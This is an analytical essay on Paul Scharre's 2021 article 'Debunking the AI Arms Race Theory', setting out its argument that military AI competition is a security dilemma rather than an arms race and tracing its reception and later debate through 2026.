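# Paul Scharre's "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory": The Argument, Its Reception and Its Record

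## Talk of an AI arms race before 2021, and what an arms race is

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) is an article by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre in the Texas National Security Review, a journal of security studies. Scharre argues that military competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is not an arms race as scholars define the term, because states spend too little on military AI to qualify. He still considers the competition dangerous because it may speed up war beyond human control and may lead militaries to field AI systems before testing them properly.

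Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, where he led the team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons. When the article came out, he was vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the author of *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons. He was addressing the phrase "AI arms race," which had become common in headlines and speeches and was used by people with opposite aims.

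### Who spoke of an AI arms race

Critics of military AI took up the phrase "arms race" early. In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter against autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had already signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that if any major power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need rare and expensive materials, the signatories expected that every significant military could mass-produce them and that they would sooner or later reach the black market.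 The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

They mostly feared that a cheap weapon would spread to everybody, including terrorists. That could happen without any state's military budget growing unusually fast, so the letter's "arms race" differs from the kind political scientists measure.

In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, Geist (2016) accepted the phrase "arms race" but argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, because they do not pick their own targets. He wanted AI researchers to begin informal talks across borders that might one day lead to arms-control agreements. Protesters continued to speak of an arms race over the next few years. In March 2018, leading AI researchers called for a boycott of a Korean university and its defence-industry partner for helping to "accelerate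 the arms race" (Defense One, 2018). A year later, the Dutch peace organisation PAX reported "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race", which Waddell (2019) covered for Axios in *Avoiding the AI weapons race*.

Officials who wanted more military AI spoke of the same race as something to enter. On 9 April 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference in Washington: "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." He said America's adversaries understood what machine learning could do for them, and it was time the United States did too. C4ISRNET's *DoD official* (2018) also reports his complaint that the Pentagon had designed its slow buying process for a period when the country had no serious technological rival. He doubted that the Pentagon could keep both the process and its lead. According to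 the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon official says America must join an arms race in weaponry* (2018), he pointed to a swarm of drones that had attacked a Russian air base in Syria that January, and asked whether defences able to stop a few drones could stop 103 of them, or 1,000.

Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, went further in an October 2020 article for Wired. He warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China" and wrote: "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Roper also called for using AI safely and effectively, as Scharre acknowledges, but he spent most of the article urging the Pentagon to move faster.

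Technology companies also used the story of an AI race for their own purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead.

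The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to measure how common such talk was. Its paper *Mainframes*, published in August 2020, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for race framing, the habit of describing competition in AI as a race that one side must win. The search covered phrases such as "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" as well as "arms race". The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the language to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to urge a change of policy or to criticise the framing itself. The Americans who most often used it to urge change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.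 In a follow-up in May 2021, CSET found that outlets for general readers had increasingly come to describe AI as a competition, while specialist foreign-policy outlets had become more varied. So by the time Scharre wrote, the specialists he was addressing had already begun to talk about AI in other ways.

### What scholars mean by an arms race

Scharre takes his strict definition of an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined whether serious disputes between major powers are more likely to end in war when the two sides have been arming against each other, so he needed to distinguish arms races from ordinary military growth. He defined an arms race as two or more states increasing their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of their rivalry, not because of domestic pressures. The states must also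 have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. A government that buys ships to keep its shipyards open is therefore not racing, and neither is a great power that arms against a small neighbour.

Wallace put the historical norm for growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and the abnormal growth of an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. A military budget that grows by 4.5 percent a year doubles in about sixteen years, while one that grows by 10 percent doubles in a little over seven, and one that grows by 25 percent in about three. Scharre's argument relies on this spending test, which asks whether military spending is growing far faster than its normal rate.

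Wallace designed his measure so that a high score required rapid growth in arms spending on both sides. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's spending, read off its rate of increase before the dispute, and multiplied the two rates. Two rivals growing at 10 percent each would score 100. If one grew at 20 percent and the other at 2, they would score 40, and two states growing at the normal rate would score about 20.

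The standard example of an arms race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany began building up a battle fleet in the late 1890s, and Britain saw this as a threat to its command of the sea. Each government answered the other's building programme with a more expensive one, which in later years included the big-gun battleships called dreadnoughts. The race lasted until war broke out in 1914. Scharre counts it and the nuclear competition of the Cold War among the classic cases in which rivals spend ever more of their national wealth and often gain little or no advantage over each other.

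The label matters because Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes. Calling the competition in AI an arms race in his sense therefore puts it in a class with an alarming record, though researchers have long disputed how alarming. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, notes that critics thought both his index and his choice of disputes were flawed. Shortt (2009), in *Arms Racing, Coercion and War*, reviews the debate. Paul Diehl, using a threshold of 8 percent average growth on both sides over three years and a smaller set of disputes, concluded in 1983 that the link with war was spurious. Horn later compared each build-up with the average for the whole period since 1816 and required it to be accelerating. Sample then tested the rival definitions against the rival lists of disputes. By Shortt's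 account, he found a strong link with war under all of them, but also found that nuclear weapons greatly reduce the risk, which matters for any comparison with the United States and China because both have them.

Some definitions have no threshold. Colin Gray's 1971 definition covers two or more parties who know they are antagonists, shape their forces with each other in mind and compete in quantity, quality or both, with "rapid increases in quantity and/or improvements in quality". Samuel Huntington had already distinguished races in numbers from races in quality in the 1950s, and the economist Christopher Green objected in *Economics of the Arms Race* that "mere spending figures" miss changes in the technology of arms. Two rivals who kept improving their targeting software while their budgets stood still could be in an arms race under Gray's definition, but not under Wallace's. Scharre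 cites Gray among the scholars who share the criterion of rapid growth in spending or forces. That reading is somewhat generous, because Gray's "and/or" also allows improvements in quality alone.

The test is also hard to apply to a single technology. In the same month as Griffin's speech, the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College reported that the Pentagon's proposed 2019 budget for unmanned systems was $9.39 billion, 25 percent more than the year before, as the Center for Public Integrity noted. That growth rate is at the top of Wallace's range, but Wallace measured a state's total military spending. Spending on a new kind of weapon can grow very fast from a small base, or at the expense of an old kind, without much effect on the total.

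### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to describe the competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. He takes this formulation from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. The reasoning starts from the lack of a world authority that could protect states from one another. Saideman, in *Why I Don't Study Arms Races*, explains the dilemma with the submarines that countries in the Indo-Pacific are buying. A government buys some to feel safer, its neighbours worry about what it might do with them and acquire new capabilities, and the first government may end up less secure than before.

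A state in a security dilemma can react by buying more weapons, but also by automating more or putting a system into service earlier. The concept does not require budgets to grow at a particular rate, so it fits a technology whose cost is hard to isolate. Meserole (2018) had applied it to AI before Scharre did, describing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* how AI might produce a new security dilemma and suggesting ways to soften it.

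States may still be right to arm. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, has pointed out that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring an attack, though the rival's response can cause trouble. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is the best policy open to a state given its surroundings. If it is, the state should arm, even though this may provoke a war. Otherwise, the build-up and the race that follows leave the state less secure and make war needlessly likely. In later work he has argued that racing can be the right choice in some circumstances, such as when new technology makes the leading power's existing weapons obsolete. Supporters of military AI could say that this is their situation. The right choice also depends on what the other side wants. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that a greedy state calls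 for deterrence, while a frightened one may become more dangerous when threatened. An outsider can seldom be sure which kind of state it is facing.

### Earlier objections to the phrase

Several writers had rejected the phrase before Scharre did. One of them, whom he quotes, is the Cambridge researcher Heather Roff. In a 2019 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she argued that competition over a technology that runs through whole economies is "not really an arms race" (quoted in Mecklin, 2019, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*), and that treating it as a military contest could produce policies that make conflict more likely. In the same issue, Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace, agreed about the label but was still concerned. She saw an accelerating competition between China and the United States in which China's rise could upset the existing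 world order.

Roff's objection rests on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that is used across the whole economy and is not itself a weapon. It is usually compared to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Scharre cites Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) for this view. Armies depend on electricity, but nobody speaks of an electricity arms race. The comparison shows why "AI" is a poor name for something states stockpile. It is less help in deciding whether there could be an arms race in particular weapons that use AI, such as drone swarms, as there was in steam-powered ships.

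Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, could not see what it would mean for a country to "win" at machine learning, in which a system picks up its rules from data, because the term covers many different tools. They wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI, but thought that describing the competition as a race would get in the way of talks with China and Russia on subjects such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons. They also expected AI to improve existing military equipment only gradually for the foreseeable future. That forecast could turn out wrong, but their objection about what winning would mean does not depend on it.

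Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also at Cambridge, were more concerned with the possible effects of such talk. In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, they distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of speaking as if there were one. They warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety even if no race was under way.

Scharre gave this worry its sharpest form in *Killer Apps* (2019), an article for Foreign Affairs. The real danger for each country, he wrote, was that all of them would believe they were in a race and "rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", not that it would fall behind in AI. He asked the reader to imagine a government developing an AI system that can break into an adversary's computer networks unnoticed. The first state to have one would gain a great deal, so a government that suspects its rival of building one is tempted to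 shorten testing and deploy early, even if the suspicion is wrong. When several states reason this way, they enter a race to the bottom on safety, in which they all cut testing short and end up with accident-prone systems.

The step that gets cut is test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the Pentagon calls TEVV. It checks that a system does what it should before anyone uses it. Verification checks whether engineers have built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job it is meant for. Validation is especially hard with machine learning, because a system can perform well on data like those it learned from but fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and in war an enemy will be trying to make it fail. Even conventional software can fail in ways its testers did not expect. Scharre recalls that the computers on F-22 fighters crashed when the jets first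 crossed the International Date Line.

Scharre criticised Griffin by name for showing no awareness of these risks, and asked officials to tone down talk of an arms race because it could become self-fulfilling. The argument is plausible, but in 2019 he supported it only with a mechanism and a parallel with self-driving cars, not with a case of a military that had cut its testing because of race talk. He later told Time's Will Henshall that his concern about AI accidents put him in a minority in national security, where people tend to prioritise staying ahead. The 2019 article, subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", also largely left aside the question of whether an arms race was happening. Scharre did not apply Wallace's definition to the competition until two years later.

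## The 2021 article: why it is not an arms race, and what is dangerous instead

### AI as a technology and as a share of the budget

Scharre begins *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* with Roff's objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He quotes Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine: "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize." Scharre allows that countries may well be racing to adopt such a technology, but mainly for economic growth, with military strength following from it.

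Scharre compares AI to the industrial revolution, using figures from the historian Paul Kennedy. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7 percent. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre infers that the largest advantages from AI may come from civilian uses, because gains in productivity compound over decades. The history supports his point that AI is much more than a military matter, but a government that studies these figures may also decide to hurry, for fear of adopting AI too late.

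Since militaries can also put AI into weapons, Scharre turns to Wallace's definition of an arms race. He thinks the United States and China arguably meet all its conditions except the one on spending. The US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre considers this far too little for an arms race. Private investment in AI is far larger, but most of it does not go into weapons, so counting it would make the word "arms" even less accurate.

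The $5 billion is a rough figure. Scharre took it from the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a Stanford University survey that relied on Bloomberg Government, a data service whose analysts searched the Pentagon's published research budget for AI keywords. They found 305 matching programmes, again worth $5.0 billion, among the 7,057 budget lines in the request for fiscal 2021. This method can count a whole drone as AI spending because its software uses AI, and the Pentagon's own figure for that year was only $841 million. But the count leaves out secret programmes and purchases of finished equipment. Even if the true sum were five times as high, it would be less than 4 percent of the Pentagon's total budget.

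Wallace measured growth, however, and a share of one year's budget doesn't show growth. Scharre also gives no figure for China, though he doesn't strictly need one, because Wallace requires abnormal growth on both sides and showing that one side lacks it is enough. He limits the claim to military AI spending "at least at present", which leaves open that an arms race could begin later.

### How a cheap competition can still do harm

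Scharre considers "security dilemma" the more accurate name for the situation. He argues that the competition might hurt both sides because new capabilities can make war itself worse for everyone. It can't do much damage through wasted money, since it takes up less than 1 percent of a military budget.

Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on them. Soldiers on both sides then suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage. The harm had little to do with how much either side spent on gas. Scharre thinks AI could similarly change war for the worse by making it too fast for people to control.

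### An arms race in speed

Given the limits of AI in 2021, Scharre expected the best military decisions to come from people and machines working together. But machines alone are faster, and in a fight a quick poor decision may beat a slow good one. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised this problem in May 2016 at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He was there to explain a strategy built on cooperation between people and machines, in which computers would help people make better decisions, as Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reports. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and these machines turn out to decide faster, "even if they're bad".

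Scharre sees a classic security dilemma here. One state automates more of its operations to react faster. This makes its rivals less safe, so they automate too. Each government acts sensibly at every step, but none ends up with an advantage in speed, and all of them have handed more decisions to machines.

Machines already control some defensive fire, for instance against missiles and rockets aimed at ships, bases and vehicles, because a person would react too slowly. Scharre worries that this could spread to much wider areas of war. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions, and American authors have called a similar scenario "hyperwar". A war might then escalate further than anyone intended, and political leaders might struggle to end it.

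Financial markets have already had a similar problem. Trading programs that buy and sell within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly plunge or jump. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading for a set time when a price moves too quickly. A circuit breaker works because it stops everybody at once, so no trader loses by stopping. States have no regulator above them, and a government that paused its automated forces alone would expose them to an enemy who had not paused. Rivals would therefore have to agree on any pause themselves, presumably before the fighting started. Rodriguez, summarizing a later interview, reports that Scharre still calls "circuit breakers" vital, though he thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic.

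This part of the argument is speculative. Scharre supports it with Work's question, the writings of a few military theorists and the comparison with markets, but he cites no case in which automated forces escalated a conflict. He also concedes that militaries want effective control over their own forces, which counts against his argument. It is hard to know in advance how much that desire would restrain a side that was losing a war.

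Despite his title, Scharre is willing to call this competition an arms race in a looser sense, which he takes from biology. In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described arms races between animals as "an unstable runaway escalation" of adaptation and counter-adaptation. Prey evolve to run faster, then so do their predators, and neither may end up better off. Scharre writes that states could similarly enter an "arms race in speed". He admits that this doesn't meet the definition used in security studies. It could go on for years without unusual growth in military budgets, so the spending test can't rule it out.

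### A race to the bottom on safety

Scharre also repeats his 2019 warning that militaries will deploy AI systems too early, this time with more evidence. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported in 2017 that deep neural networks, the basis of most recent progress in AI, were still immature in reliability and several related respects. The group doubted that engineers could verify and validate these networks as they do other software. AI therefore needs new and probably slower kinds of testing, while competition gives militaries a reason to test less.

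Scharre uses older technology to show that militaries do sometimes skimp on testing. The V-22 Osprey tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 US service members. Nineteen of them died in one crash in April 2000, after the aircraft entered a vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift because the aircraft is sinking fast with little forward speed. This can happen to any helicopter, but on the V-22 one rotor can lose lift before the other. The aircraft then rolls sharply and dives, and near the ground the pilot may have no time to recover.

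Scharre writes that the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of this hazard. His figures go back to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the audit office of the US Congress, in which the 103 are test conditions for the aircraft's flying qualities more broadly, including the vortex ring state. Managers cut the number to 49 to save time and money, and only 33 of those were flown. The remaining 16 were at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavily loaded aircraft. The broader description does little to excuse the programme, because the official report on the aircraft's operational trials, quoted in the letter, found that incomplete earlier testing had left the pilots' manual without adequate warnings about fast descents. This is unusually direct evidence that skipped tests left crews less prepared for a danger that killed people.

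Scharre's figures on accidents in general are weaker support. He notes that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents caused nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces. He concludes that militaries regard a certain number of accidents as a normal part of their work. His numbers are sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths Since 2006* (2021) lists 5,419 such deaths up to April 2021. But many of them had little to do with new equipment. The Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022) reports that 39 percent of accidental deaths involved vehicles, and that alcohol or drugs played a part in 14 percent. Accidental deaths also fell from over 500 a year in 2006–2008 to about 300 in 2021. Scharre does not compare the deaths with those of civilians of the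 same age, so his figures show that military life is dangerous but are weak evidence of how willing commanders are to field untested technology.

Scharre answers the objection that militaries are too slow and conservative to rush anything by arguing that adopting a technology takes many steps, and that a military can move slowly through some while hurrying others. The F-35 fighter is a good example, because it took 25 years from its conception to its first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. Breaking Defense (2012) reported that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called that decision "acquisition malpractice". Time's *The Pentagon's Top Weapons Buyer Wrote This Headline* quotes him at greater length, blaming misplaced faith in design tools and simulations, which had led planners to think they need not worry about finding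 problems in tests. The aircraft still had problems much more recently, when GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* described late deliveries and aircraft that did not fully meet their specifications.

But neither aircraft shows how rivalry with another state affects testing, and neither case involves AI. GAO attributed the Pentagon's testing problems to domestic funding pressure. A failed test made a programme look less attractive and could lead to funding cuts, so managers had an incentive to put off difficult tests. The V-22's manager told Wired that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Time's writer could see no threat that justified rushing the F-35. Scharre's examples of competition come from business. He suggests that pressure to beat other companies to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and automated flight controls, citing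 reports on Uber and Boeing's 737 Max.

So Scharre has good evidence that militaries cut testing under pressure, but he has to infer that a foreign rival would create that pressure. The inference is reasonable, since fear of China could lead Congress to set the kind of deadline that hurt the V-22. But fear could also have the opposite effect, because a government that expects to fight soon has more reason to want weapons that work. Scharre adds that organisations under pressure can misjudge the risk, as sociologists have concluded NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Pentagon officials did not knowingly accept 30 deaths in order to get the V-22. Nobody knows a new technology's accident rate beforehand, so it is easy to believe that more testing can be safely postponed.

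### Why believing in a race can be enough

Scharre warns about perceptions of a race as well as actual races. The following example, which is not Scharre's, shows how a mistaken belief could do damage. Two rival states each have a new military AI system, and each must decide whether to test it fully or cut testing short, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
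|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −2, B: 1 |
| **A cuts testing** | A: 1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Both states do best if both test their systems. A state that tests while its rival cuts testing falls behind and does worst. If both cut it, neither gets ahead and both have accident-prone systems.

Let p be the chance, as A sees it, that B will cut testing. If A tests fully, it can expect 2(1 − p) − 2p, or 2 − 4p. If A cuts testing, it can expect (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Testing is better only when p is below one half. At p = 0.4, testing is worth 0.4 to A and cutting is worth 0.2. At p = 0.6, testing is worth −0.4 and cutting is worth −0.2, so A should cut.

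Suppose both governments start with p at 0.4, and then speeches and headlines about an AI arms race convince each that the other is probably rushing. If p rises to 0.6 on both sides, both cut testing and get −1 instead of 2, although each would have preferred to test if it trusted the other to do the same. Each then sees its rival cutting testing, as it had feared, and has no reason to notice that its original fear was wrong.

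The result depends on the numbers. If a state that cut testing while its rival tested gained 3 instead of 1, cutting would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and calmer language would not help. The hacking tool that Scharre imagined in his 2019 article may be closer to this case, because it gives a great advantage to whoever has it first. His advice about language works best where a hurried, unreliable system is worth less than a reliable one that arrives a little later. That is probably true of many military systems, but nobody has measured it.

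### What Scharre recommends

Scharre argues that the most important near-term step is for the Pentagon to improve its own TEVV. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded in 2019 that existing procedures were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, thought that AI would need an entirely new type of TEVV. Scharre welcomed a memorandum of May 2021 in which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a new framework for testing. He notes that strict procedures already work elsewhere in the armed forces, giving the US Navy's submarine service an extremely low accident rate.

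This remedy requires no trust in an adversary. Scharre disagrees with officials who treat safety as a burden that only the United States carries, because he thinks well-tested systems will also perform better in the long run. In the example above, suppose better testing made A's systems so much more effective that A got 0 instead of −2 when it tested and B did not. A would then do best to test, whether or not it expected B to test.

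Scharre also wants states to encourage each other to test. They won't share every technical detail, but they could reveal something about how they check their systems. They could also send costly signals, which are actions expensive enough to be more credible than talk, such as funding safety research or test facilities. A rival may still have doubts, because funding a test range does not prove that engineers tested a particular weapon properly.

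Scharre repeats his 2019 advice that states should avoid talk of an "AI arms race". He understands why American officials seldom mention the risks of military AI. They are trying to hurry a slow bureaucracy, and they may worry that AI engineers will refuse to work with the military. He offers the commission's report as a model of greater frankness, since it called for faster adoption but also gave a chapter to the dangers. Yet the commission also predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing, and Scharre has no doubt that both care less about safety than the United States does. Such statements may be true, but they make states more likely to expect a rival to cut testing, much as talk of a race does, so changing the vocabulary solves only part of the problem.

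Finally, he proposed confidence-building measures, such as joint declarations and codes of conduct, which make rivals' behaviour easier to predict. Academics from different countries had already begun informal talks, and he hoped governments would follow. He saw no guarantee, however, that Russia or China would take part in good faith.

Scharre does not ask the United States to stop competing. He writes that a country can admit that competition in space, cyberspace or nuclear weapons is risky without having to disarm alone, and he sees AI in the same way. In an interview a few weeks later, which his think tank, CNAS, announced in *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021), he also discussed the need to use technology better than America's adversaries do.

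## How the argument was received and used, 2021 to 2026

### Who cites the article, and for what

Two later works that cite *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* use it for little beyond the claim in its title. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, sorts the political risks of AI into twelve kinds and writes that the competition may not be an arms race but still works like a security dilemma. The references suggest that Arda did not take this view from Scharre, although it is close to his own conclusion. Arda cites Scharre, together with Roff and with Pascal and Hwang, only for the view that there is no arms race, and relies on Meserole's 2018 essay for the security dilemma. Arda does draw on Scharre's worry about the speed of war, but from a different 2021 paper that Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz. Arda also keeps the phrase "AI Arms Race" as the name of the first of the twelve risks.

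The other work is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University. In a footnote, Abiri lists Scharre among scholars who have challenged the story of an AI arms race. He then sets their question aside and asks whether weaker regulation would make a country safer even if the race were real. Neither his argument nor Arda's depends on Scharre's figures for military spending.

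Several other writers reached similar conclusions without mentioning Scharre, including James Lewis, a technology specialist at the think tank CEPA, and two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Roff and others had made much the same case before 2021, so the similarity is not evidence that Scharre influenced these later writers. Officials kept using the language he had asked them to drop. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race", and a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026, quoted by Singh (2026) in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, referred to "the AI arms race" as a given.

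People who argue over whether AI is an arms race often treat three claims as one: that the competition fits a definition, that a country benefits from going faster, and that calling it a race helps to make it one. Any of these can be true without the others. Britain and Germany were in an arms race before 1914 by any usual definition, but it is doubtful that either gained from it. A country could also gain from developing AI faster while its military budget stayed the same.

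### Whether the competition fits the definition

Safety researchers who discuss an AI race are mostly concerned with how competitors behave. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside named an "AI race" as one of four main sources of danger. By Arda's summary, they meant a competitive environment that leads to the deployment of unsafe AI. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe race dynamics as a "risk amplifier". They argue that pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing makes every other kind of risk more likely and more severe, whether it comes from misuse or from a system that pursues the wrong goals.

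There is a good case for using the word this way. If two rivals both skip testing, the resulting accidents will be just as severe even if their military budgets grew by only 2 percent. Software also costs little to copy, so a military could change how it fights without spending much more, and Wallace's test would not detect the change.

Scharre already grants most of this in his article, and even allows for an "arms race in speed". His remaining objection is the practical one that officials who believe they are in an arms race may hurry. He and the safety researchers therefore agree about much of the danger and disagree mainly about how the term "arms race" will affect people who hear it.

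Lewis objects instead that nobody can tell who is ahead. In earlier arms races, governments could count battleships or missiles. AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support any story by choosing among them. He sees the competition as mostly commercial, among dozens of private firms, and thinks revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. He adds that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though people now speak of a cyber arms race, which weakens the comparison. Lewis also sees much of the current alarm as left over from the nuclear age, so he and Scharre both reject the "arms race" label but disagree about how much there is to fear.

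Arbel and Tokson object that a race has a finish line and AI has none. The space race effectively ended with the Moon landing, whereas military AI will keep improving and each side will keep copying the other. This is a sound objection to the promise that America can "win", but it does not show that there is no arms race. The Cold War nuclear competition had no finish line either, and Wallace's definition of an arms race doesn't require one.

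In 2025 Stefka Schmid and colleagues published "Arms Race or Innovation Race?" in the journal Geopolitics, and Abiri counts them among those who challenge the usual story. An innovation race would need a different test from Wallace's, because rivals could fund one almost entirely with private money.

### Whether going faster pays

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what would be good for them. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because they are not in a chess tournament. AI developers may likewise be racing in a situation that does not reward speed. She also compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Since nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers,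 seeing a neighbour pull one in is a poor reason to want the biggest.

Grace goes further than Scharre by doubting that hurrying is clearly sensible even for a government that cares only about itself. In Scharre's security dilemma, each government acts sensibly at every step, and the harm comes from their combined actions.

Her claim depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it matters, as a rough calculation that is not hers illustrates. Suppose hurrying raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points and the chance that its own AI causes a disaster by 5 points. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if the disaster would be less than six times as bad as coming first is good. It would make sense for a government that has an expensive software failure in mind, but not for one that fears losing control of its own weapons. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people's confidence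 that hurrying is worthwhile is hard to justify.

Caution at home provides much less safety if the disaster would cross borders and the rival is going to hurry anyway, because the disaster may then start in another country. This is the best reply to Grace, but it assumes that the rival has already made up its mind. She points out that people use the supposed race to justify giving up on coordination, since they presume that the other side is firmly committed to winning. If hurrying doesn't benefit the other side either, it has a reason to consider coordinating.

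Arbel and Tokson argue that winning the race is also worth less than it seems, because a lead in AI does not last. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Abiri makes the same point, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

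Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines, have lasted for decades because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI needs enormous numbers of chips, so a country could quickly lose its lead in AI methods but keep its lead in computing power.

A short lead could also matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubted in May 2026 that this would give anyone a lasting advantage, because they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Four months later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Rivals can go through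 the same process, so the lead may still not last, but a few months' head start is worth more than it seemed in the spring.

In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argued that faster development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could make relations between states more stable.

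### Whether calling it a race makes it one

Many others have echoed Scharre's warning that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. They argue that each government's new investment looks to its rival like further proof that the race is real. Like Scharre, they call the result a security dilemma. This argument fits poorly with their paper's title, because a race that two governments have talked themselves into is still real, however foolish its origin.

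*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge University, raises the same concern. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection, thinks competition over AI is inevitable, but that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism, pushes aside middle powers such as the United Kingdom and leaves less room for collaboration. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as real strategic need. Under Wallace's definition, a build-up that came from domestic pressures wouldn't be an arms race.

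The better evidence comes from two historical cases in which Americans raced a rival that was not racing, both recounted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). In the late 1950s, leading experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pressed for a crash programme to close the "missile gap". A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. Earlier, many of the scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb had feared that Germany was building one, but Hitler decided against a crash effort in June 1942.

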